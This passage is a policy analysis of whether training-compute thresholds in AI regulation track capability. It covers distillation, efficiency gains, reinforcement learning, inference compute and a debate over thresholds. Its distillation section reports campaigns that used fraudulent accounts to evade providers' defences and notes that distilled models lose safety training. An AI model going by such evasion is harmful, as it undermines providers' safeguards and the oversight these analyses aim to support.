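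The proportions are quite different when the student matches the teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining, because generating the training targets then takes a lot of compute. For example, training a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.8×10^23 FLOP, not counting the teacher. Running a dense 405-billion-parameter teacher over the same tokens takes 8.1×10^24 FLOP, about 17 times as much, and training a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes another 3.8×10^25.

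Published figures for the efficiency of distillation often include only the compute used to train the student. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Including the teacher's training raises that 3% to at least 103%. Epoch AI also says that policies typically count the student's training run and ignore the teacher's, although the EU does count the generation of synthetic data. Generating that data can take substantial compute even without a formal teacher. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, it came to about 25% of the pretraining compute, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the text.

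### Learning from a rival's model

The teacher can belong to another company, as the phi-4 example shows. The large American developers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and in 2026 they accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale.

In a February 2026 memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new methods for evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which has distillation in its title, was published the same day. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, attributed over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.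 In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven companies and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
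| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Anthropic says the seventh company, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic based these attributions on its own account data, and it competes with the labs it names. It has also used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Three US security agencies have made similar accusations in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of how they develop models.

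DeepSeek had answered earlier accusations in 2025, when the journal *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but said the web pages used to train the base model may have contained AI-generated text. The Chinese government responded in September 2026 by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

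It is much less clear how much this improved the Chinese models. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, examined the February figures in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects). He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That could meaningfully improve post-training, since the fine-tuning dataset used in Olmo 3's post-training had only about 20 billion tokens. But Lambert didn't think it was crucial to the labs' post-training abilities.

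The September numbers are larger. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges alone would amount to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. However, Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation now contributes less to the final result. He thinks it is most useful for getting a model started in a new domain, after which the developer still has to do extensive reinforcement learning with the model's own attempts.

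The US agencies say in their advisory that Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher, because it came out only about a month before K3, which appeared in July 2026. The advisory's claims about DeepSeek have a timing problem too. It lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and V3, but all three came out after the original R1 and could have contributed only to later versions.

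Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can significantly improve coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures for the gains. The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried, not how much its model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) rightly points out that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector owes to distillation.

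The main effect of distillation on compute counts is that part of the work happens on another company's chips. If the teacher had 100 billion active parameters (Anthropic doesn't publish the number), generating 400 billion tokens would take about 8×10^22 FLOP, which is small compared with any of the main thresholds. Training the teacher could have taken a thousand times more compute, and the student's developer has no way of knowing the figure. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the compute DeepSeek ran itself. The US agencies call the company's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

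### What a student doesn't get from its teacher

Distillation passes on a model's manner more easily than its ability. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model gave no clear answer when casually asked who it worked for. It named OpenAI in seven of eight samples after fine-tuning on text by GPT-4o, and Anthropic in seven of eight after fine-tuning on text by Claude Sonnet 4. So a model that identifies itself as Claude has probably trained on Claude's text, but its answer isn't evidence that it has Claude's skills. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reported a similar result. Human raters liked small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, but the fine-tuning hardly narrowed the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training text barely covered.

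The R1 students improved far more than those early imitations, probably because they started from stronger base models and trained on long worked solutions. But a student still can't store all the facts its teacher can. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model can store 8 gigabytes of facts, and the 671-billion-parameter R1 can store 168. Choosing a teacher is also partly guesswork. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to train better students with the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often an unexpectedly small model. Apple's *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* found that a teacher's guidance was most useful where the student's attempt had failed and became noisy where it had succeeded. It also found that the best set-up depended on both the student and the task.

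Anthropic's findings suggest that the gains can still spread beyond the subjects in the training text. The company says a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects, and that the safeguards on Anthropic's own models don't carry over. DeepSeek's R1 went through a reinforcement learning stage for safety, with a reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documented no such training for the distilled versions.

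Most importantly, a student needs a teacher, and someone has to pay to train that teacher. Students occasionally overtake their teachers. Lambert believes that Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus checkpoints. But developers can't count on that, and new capabilities mostly appear first in models trained with a lot of compute. A threshold on a model's own training compute can cover those models, but it is much less likely to cover a student that reaches similar scores a few months later after a fine-tuning run of 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP.

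## Better algorithms, post-training and inference compute

A distilled student model takes little compute to train because another developer has already trained its teacher. Developers who start from scratch also need less compute over time to reach a given level of capability, because researchers keep finding better training methods and better ways to select training text. After pretraining, a developer can add capability through reinforcement learning, and a user can get better results from the finished model by letting it work longer on a task.

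### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

effective compute = A × C

C is the number of operations the chips perform, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calls A the algorithmic multiplier. If reaching a given loss took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 but takes only 10^24 in 2026, then A is 10, and a 2026 run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute (A × C) of 10^26 FLOP in 2024 terms.

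The direct way to measure A is to fix a target, such as a loss or a benchmark score, and compare how much compute successive methods need to reach it. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss, provides such data. But developers rarely train models to a common target, so researchers usually fit a scaling law to many published models and let it improve with time.

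In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. They started from the Chinchilla law and assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful at a steady rate. After t years, N in the formula becomes N × e^(at) and D becomes D × e^(bt). Since training compute is proportional to N times D, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. For models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that it halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% range was wide, at roughly 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. They also found that growth in physical compute contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

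In *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, a news article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), Ho acknowledged that a shortage of good data made the formula hard to fit and that the method doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

### Savings that grow with scale

A single rate for A assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in 2025 with experiments that measured the effects of innovations from 2012 to 2023. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a forum post by one of the researchers, the savings from new algorithms grew as models used more compute.

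The compute saving from a new method grows with scale when the method improves the exponent in the scaling law. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as C^(−0.15) with an old method and as C^(−0.18) with a new one, where C is training compute in FLOP. To match what the new method achieves with C FLOP, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.18/0.15), or C^1.2, so the saving grows as C^0.2. A new method that halves the compute needed at 10^19 FLOP would then reduce it by a factor of about 32 at 10^25 FLOP.

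Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the large-scale gain to one change of this kind, the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer. If so, an average rate for 2012 to 2023 may be a poor guide to later years, because the field made that switch only once. However, a forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that the Gundlach team's ablations (training runs that leave out one technique at a time) covered only six techniques, such as the AdamW optimiser and two forms of normalisation. They left out much of what DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 rely on, including fine-grained mixtures of experts and a compressed form of attention. The objection has some merit, because Tian and colleagues found that mixtures of experts also save more compute at larger budgets.

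In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han separated the contributions of data and training recipes. They took a public recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year. A FLOP count captures none of the data gain, because training on a token of carefully filtered text takes the same six operations per parameter as training on a token of junk.

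Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's upper threshold, and they tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks. If savings grow with scale, 1.9 is probably too low for frontier models. The figure also covers only what developers have published.

Estimates are much higher when they measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing benchmark score falls. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests the rate in its title, and rates of 16 to 26 a year for some score ranges come up in the comments. One commenter found those plausible as a fall in the compute needed to reach a score, but too high as a measure of algorithmic progress. Distillation is one likely reason for the difference, since a student model's training compute doesn't include the teacher's. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the rate of progress in post-training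 among the big open problems.

### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years. If efficiency triples each year, performance that took 10^26 FLOP to reach takes 10^25 FLOP after about 2.1 years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10^26 becomes 10^25 |
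|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Patel and Han, both gains multiplied | 3.6 |
| 2.8 | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 |
| 3 | Round figure | 2.1 |
| 16 | Lower benchmark-based rate | 0.8 |
| 60 | Highest benchmark-based rate | 0.6 |

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If efficiency has tripled every year since, a training run of that size in December 2026 achieves what would have taken 2.7×10^26 FLOP in December 2023. A developer could use 3.7×10^23 FLOP to match a 2023 model that was exactly at the threshold.

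At the same time, the pretraining compute of the largest training runs has grown four to five times a year, according to Epoch AI. Because of these two trends, models with the capabilities that worried legislators in 2023 can now fall below a fixed threshold, while many models above it are far behind the best. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the models that have fallen behind, but also more of those with the capabilities that worried legislators.

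Efficiency may also be improving faster than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the pace of AI research and development at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, probably because of Anthropic's own use of AI. METR's range was from 30% faster to three times as fast (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown*). Anthropic did not let METR publish the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. If the doubled pace applied fully to efficiency, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the tenfold drift would take about a year.

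### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until late 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence of how pretraining was going at the leading companies. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The scores use natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so they correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

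METR analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper covers log-perplexities for 13 models on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not seen in training. In a fit with two straight lines, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

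The record doesn't show how much of this came from training compute. OpenAI plotted loss against date, though Raschka would have preferred training FLOP. Any of larger runs, better algorithms or better data would produce the same downward line.

Even the combined gain in effective compute is hard to work out, because nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss possible on this text. Suppose the loss above the floor is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.15. Reducing the total loss from 0.80 to 0.70 would then take 2.4 times the effective compute if the floor were zero, 15 times if it were 0.5, and 100 times if it were 0.6. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki includes the unknown floor among the problems with using the metric as a limit.

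The sudden change of slope may also have a fairly mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then scale up with the compute it had available. On this account, OpenAI was partly catching up in 2026, and the new slope may not last. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone rules it out.

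Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and a newer tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each token harder to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't, the early slope is too flat and the factor of seven is too high. The test set is also small and consists of code, which developers have emphasised more in recent training. The use of code may not matter much, because Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight models' results on code, web text and other material correlated strongly.

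For compute thresholds, the flat part of the record is at least as interesting as the steep part. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The newer model was far more capable, so most of the improvement must have come after pretraining. (A flat loss doesn't mean that algorithms stood still, either. OpenAI may have used the savings to make its models cheaper.)

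### Why reinforcement learning can buy more per FLOP

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI with his company's loss curve, which also falls over time. But he stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

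In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. The program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get +0.75 and the others −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make every token of the better attempts more likely and every token of the worse ones less likely.

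This method uses a lot of compute for little feedback. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Generating and training on eight attempts of 10,000 tokens each therefore takes about 640,000 operations per parameter and gives the model eight scores. In pretraining, the same compute would cover about 107,000 tokens, and the model would be given the right answer for each one.

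It can still be the better investment, for several reasons:

- Large pretraining runs are far along a flat curve. With an exponent of 0.15, another 10% of pretraining compute reduces the loss above the floor by only 1.4%.
- The base model often has the necessary knowledge but uses it unreliably. If it solves a type of problem once in ten attempts, reinforcement learning can make the successful approach its usual one.
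- Models learn to reason at greater length before they answer, so some of the gain comes from compute that users spend later.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though this is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the figures. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024 after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model.

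A threshold that adds up pretraining and post-training compute weights their FLOP equally, so it underrates models like these. But the early returns to reasoning training may not last. When Epoch AI wrote, the compute used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute would match it within half a year, and after that it couldn't outpace growth in a company's total compute for long. Grok 4 reportedly used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, about 10^26 FLOP. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, judges that this didn't improve its performance much, though he calls the evidence inconclusive.

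The longer record suggests that reasoning models sped up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three of four metrics at about the time these models appeared. The exception is an index based on a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and the use of reasoning tokens within the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

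Ivanov estimated the share of progress that pretraining loss doesn't explain. He fitted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to the base model's log-perplexity and the release date. The scores came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among models with equal log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of its progress came from something other than better pretraining loss. Some of that half could come from distilling closed models, which may be less important at the companies that train those models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to them.

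### Spending compute after training

Whoever runs a trained model can decide how much compute to spend on each task. This can happen in several ways.

The model can reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps, checking them and starting again when something fails. A user can also take many samples. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

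1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p of 2% of succeeding, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if the user can tell which one is right. They work well for computer code with good tests, and much less well for an essay or an untested laboratory protocol.

A team of agents divides a large task between several copies of a model, each with its own part and its own record of the work so far, while other copies check the results. Teams can work on projects that would overload a single copy, but they use tokens to coordinate, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Software around the model also increases what it can do. Epoch AI gives the examples of o3, which did significantly better with tools than without, and Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to external tools and databases. According to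 Epoch AI, neither required more training compute.

Inference on a single task uses very little compute compared with training. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 37 billion active parameters takes about 7.4×10^13 FLOP. Using 100,000 times as much compute would take 7.4×10^18 FLOP, about two millionths of what it took to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Doing this for every user would be prohibitively expensive. At normal usage, a dense model's inference compute equals its pretraining compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, since 2N × 3D = 6ND. At 100,000 times the usual compute per request, it would reach that point after 1/100,000 as many requests.

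Ord cites a 2023 Epoch AI study by Villalobos and Atkinson on how far inference compute can substitute for pretraining compute. In the trade-offs they examined, ten times the inference compute improved performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute, but the gains often levelled off after a few orders of magnitude. At those rates, matching a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would take 10 to about 125 times the inference compute.

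Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. This is within the measured range for that increase, about 8×10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. But it assumes that the gains continue over four orders of magnitude, where older methods often levelled off. Newer models can use more inference compute. OpenAI's o3 was able to use 10,000 times as much as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, but this comparison doesn't measure how much training compute the extra inference replaced.

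### Ord's analysis of what follows for governance

For Ord, the consequences depend on where the inference happens. If companies mainly use it at deployment, to answer requests, then capability becomes something that users pay for each time:

- The same chips can run fewer copies of a new model. If each task takes 100 times the compute, the developer can serve 1% as many tasks on launch day.
- The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than human wages. That would give policymakers and safety researchers some time to study them before they spread.
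- Stolen or openly released models lose some of their value, because whoever has the parameters still has to pay for the inference.
- Companies can spread inference over many data centres. This makes it harder to follow progress by watching the largest sites, and it weakens export controls and checks on cloud customers.

Ord also raises an important exception to the third point. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs good answers to a few questions rather than a service for millions of people, and can afford to spend heavily on inference for each question. That spending makes more models good enough for the purpose, including models below a compute threshold. As Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training*, the thresholds don't count compute used after release.

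Ord's deployment scenario assumes that pretrained models stay near GPT-5's level or improve only slowly. This looked reasonable when he wrote in October 2025. OpenAI's loss record has since shown pretraining improving quickly again, so at least one leading company is scaling pretraining too.

Companies can also use inference to train new models. The simplest way is to have a reasoning model write proofs and programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and train the next model on them. In a more ambitious version, called iterated distillation and amplification, the developer gives a model more inference compute to improve its answers, trains a new model to match those answers without the extra compute, and repeats this with the new model.

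The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its network suggested moves, a search algorithm used the network thousands of times to look ahead, and training then moved the network's suggestions towards what the search had found. Within 72 hours, it won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The network alone played at a professional level, but by the usual rating formula it would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

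Nobody knows how far this works for language models. A game of Go has a clear winner, but many useful tasks have no automatic check, and Ord considered it significant that no company had visibly succeeded by late 2025. By 2026 it was common to train specialist models and distill them into one, which resembles a single round of the loop.

A compute count handles this case better in one respect, because inference during training is part of training compute and so moves a model towards the threshold. But on Ord's reading, the AI Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve its best internal model before anyone outside knew. He concludes that companies should have to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

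### Whether stronger base models keep their lead

Ord accepts that part of the case for compute thresholds survives, because models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference compute, and the most capable models will probably still be among them. Epoch AI likewise expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing at the highest levels of compute spending.

A better base model can keep its advantage under repeated sampling. If a weak model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and a strong one in 5%, the weak model needs about 229 attempts for a 90% chance of success, while the strong one needs about 45. A model that never produces the right answer gains nothing from more attempts. On easier problems, though, enough attempts bring both models' success rates close to 100%, and the advantage disappears.

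Some evidence suggests that stronger base models also gain more from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero scored 71% on AIME 2024, while the much smaller Qwen model scored 47% after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning. But the base models differed in more than size, and DeepSeek may not have tuned its method well for the smaller one.

If the advantage holds, training compute remains useful for finding the models most likely to be at the frontier, but is less useful for finding every model that can do a particular dangerous task. A model well below the frontier may need ten times as many attempts as the best one, but that matters little to someone who has a single task and enough money to pay for the extra attempts.

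The amount of pretraining a given capability requires is also uncertain. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a developer could build one without another large pretraining run, and a compute threshold would reflect the added capability only if it counted post-training compute.

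## How closely training compute has tracked capability

A compute threshold is a screening test that can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute or flag a harmless one trained with a lot. How often it makes either mistake depends on how well compute predicts capability. The prediction is fairly good among models from the same period, poor across several years, and weak among the few leading models that regulators care about most.

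### What a correlation can hide

AI benchmarks tend to rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean an identical order. Because of this similarity, Epoch AI combined benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it designed to compare models over periods long enough for single benchmarks to become too easy. The index's median correlation with its component benchmarks is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46. A model's overall score can therefore be a poor guide to a particular skill, which matters for dangerous skills such as hacking.

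Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with training compute but gives no figure. Capability is also strongly correlated with release date, and newer models have generally used more compute. A model from 2019 ranks below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so a sample that includes models from both years will show a high correlation between compute and capability, whatever caused the progress.

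A rough calculation can separate the effect of compute from that of date. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but by only 6 points a year among models without reasoning training. If compute for the largest training runs grew fourfold a year and efficiency tripled, those 6 points came from a 12-fold rise in effective compute. At that rate, a tenfold rise in compute would add about 5.6 points and a fourfold rise about 3.4. That leaves 10.6 of the 14 points for everything else that improved during the year.

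Developers also differ in skill, data and luck. Suppose these differences scatter scores around the trend with a standard deviation of 4 points, which is only a guess. Two models would then compare as follows:

| Model with more compute | Its expected lead | Chance that it scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the compute, same date | 5.6 points | 84% |
| Twice the compute, same date | 1.7 points | 62% |
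| 10 times the compute, but a year older | −5.0 points | 19% |

With twice the scatter, the chances would be 69%, 56% and 33%. Either way, compute is useful for telling a large training run from a small one at a given date, much less useful for ranking two large runs, and misleading when one model is a year older than the other.

Under the same assumptions, compute can correlate strongly with score across a varied group of models but still be a poor way to rank frontier models. The correlation would be 0.81 in a varied group where compute has a standard deviation of a factor of 10, but only 0.27 among frontier models, where the factor might be 1.6.

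By these estimates, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute and otherwise equal methods would trail by 5.6 points, which the frontier gains in about five months. This suggests that a threshold set between the two would separate their levels of capability for about that long. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and was of similar quality with about a twelfth of the training compute, though its sparse design explains much of the lower compute. Open-weight developers as a group have not been closing the gap, since their best score in Ivanov's data rose by 13.3 points a year, slightly less than the overall frontier.

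In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that accuracy on two benchmarks rises with compute, but that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones trained with the same amount. The analysis excludes many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. The published correlations are therefore weakest as evidence about frontier models, about which developers disclose the least.

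### Similar pretraining, different scores

The companies' own figures fill part of that gap. When Kaplan responded to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, he compared models whose loss was similar but whose capabilities were not. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
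| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

(Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare Anthropic's losses with OpenAI's.)

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. At 5.6 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a developer relying on pretraining alone would have needed more than 8,000 times the compute to gain as much. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, so OpenAI probably used much more compute to pretrain it, yet it scores 12 points lower. A threshold on pretraining compute that fell between the two would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, the more capable model.

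That reversal happened while reasoning training was new and only some models had it. Once every leading developer uses a method, the models trained with the most compute can move ahead again. But regulators have to work with the models available at the time, and during such a transition, ranking models by compute can give the wrong order of capability for many months.

### Heim and Koessler's case, and Hooker's objection

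Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute is the most suitable metric currently available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny, though they accept that it is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Direct tests of capability, estimates of risk, and effective compute would be better proxies but are much harder to measure. Compute providers can also check how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works.

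They want the threshold to be an initial filter, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also proposes. Crossing it should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results should determine which safety measures a model needs. On this view, a false alarm leads to some extra paperwork and testing, and regulators can later lift any precautions that prove unnecessary.

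Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued in a 2024 essay that the relation between compute and risk is too unstable to base regulation on compute thresholds. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a Cohere policy primer based on her essay, argues that better data, post-training and new architectures can raise capability without more training compute. It also argues that risk depends on things compute doesn't measure, such as what the training data contained, how people use the model, and how much safety training it received.

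The primer's main evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates with 22 times as many parameters. But this comparison uses parameter counts, while the thresholds are set in operations. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times the compute. The primer also cites Cohere's own Aya 23 8B, which beat BLOOM 176B. Despite its parameter count, BLOOM trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which comes to 3.9×10^23 FLOP, roughly half the compute of Llama-3 8B.

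Even after this correction, Llama-3 8B did better than Falcon with a fifth of the compute, and it came out only about seven months later. This supports Hooker's claim that the relation between compute and capability shifts quickly. It is weaker evidence about the laws, because both models are well below 10^25 FLOP and a threshold for the most advanced models didn't need to distinguish between them.

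A later case supports her point about risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the models' training compute nor a general capability score would have revealed that weakness.

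Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. They have a point about purpose, because a threshold can be a useful filter even if it ranks models badly. But later developments have weakened parts of their own case. They expected the relation between compute and risk to change gradually, and then reasoning training more than doubled the yearly gain on Epoch AI's index.

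They also recommended counting only pretraining compute, because scaling laws describe pretraining, developers fine-tune the same model many times, and fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, or 14% in the largest case they knew of. Yet they cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Including a stage that uses 1% of the compute would barely change the count. For newer models with heavy reinforcement learning, such as Grok 4, leaving out training after pretraining would also understate the compute used.

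The claim that compute is hard to evade holds for a given architecture and training algorithm, as its proponents specify, but developers can change both. A sparse design alone can reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability several times over, and developers adopt such designs to save money, without considering the law.

The remaining argument for a compute threshold is that it compares well with the alternatives. Hooker shows that a fixed threshold goes out of date and that some models below it will be dangerous, but doesn't offer another measure that a developer can calculate before training starts.

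### Claude models below 10^26

The best evidence yet about the frontier came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less compute than that. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms.

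The post gives no totals for individual models and no counting method. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training. Other choices remain unclear, such as whether Anthropic counts compute used to generate synthetic data or train teacher models. It also matters whether the company trained in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

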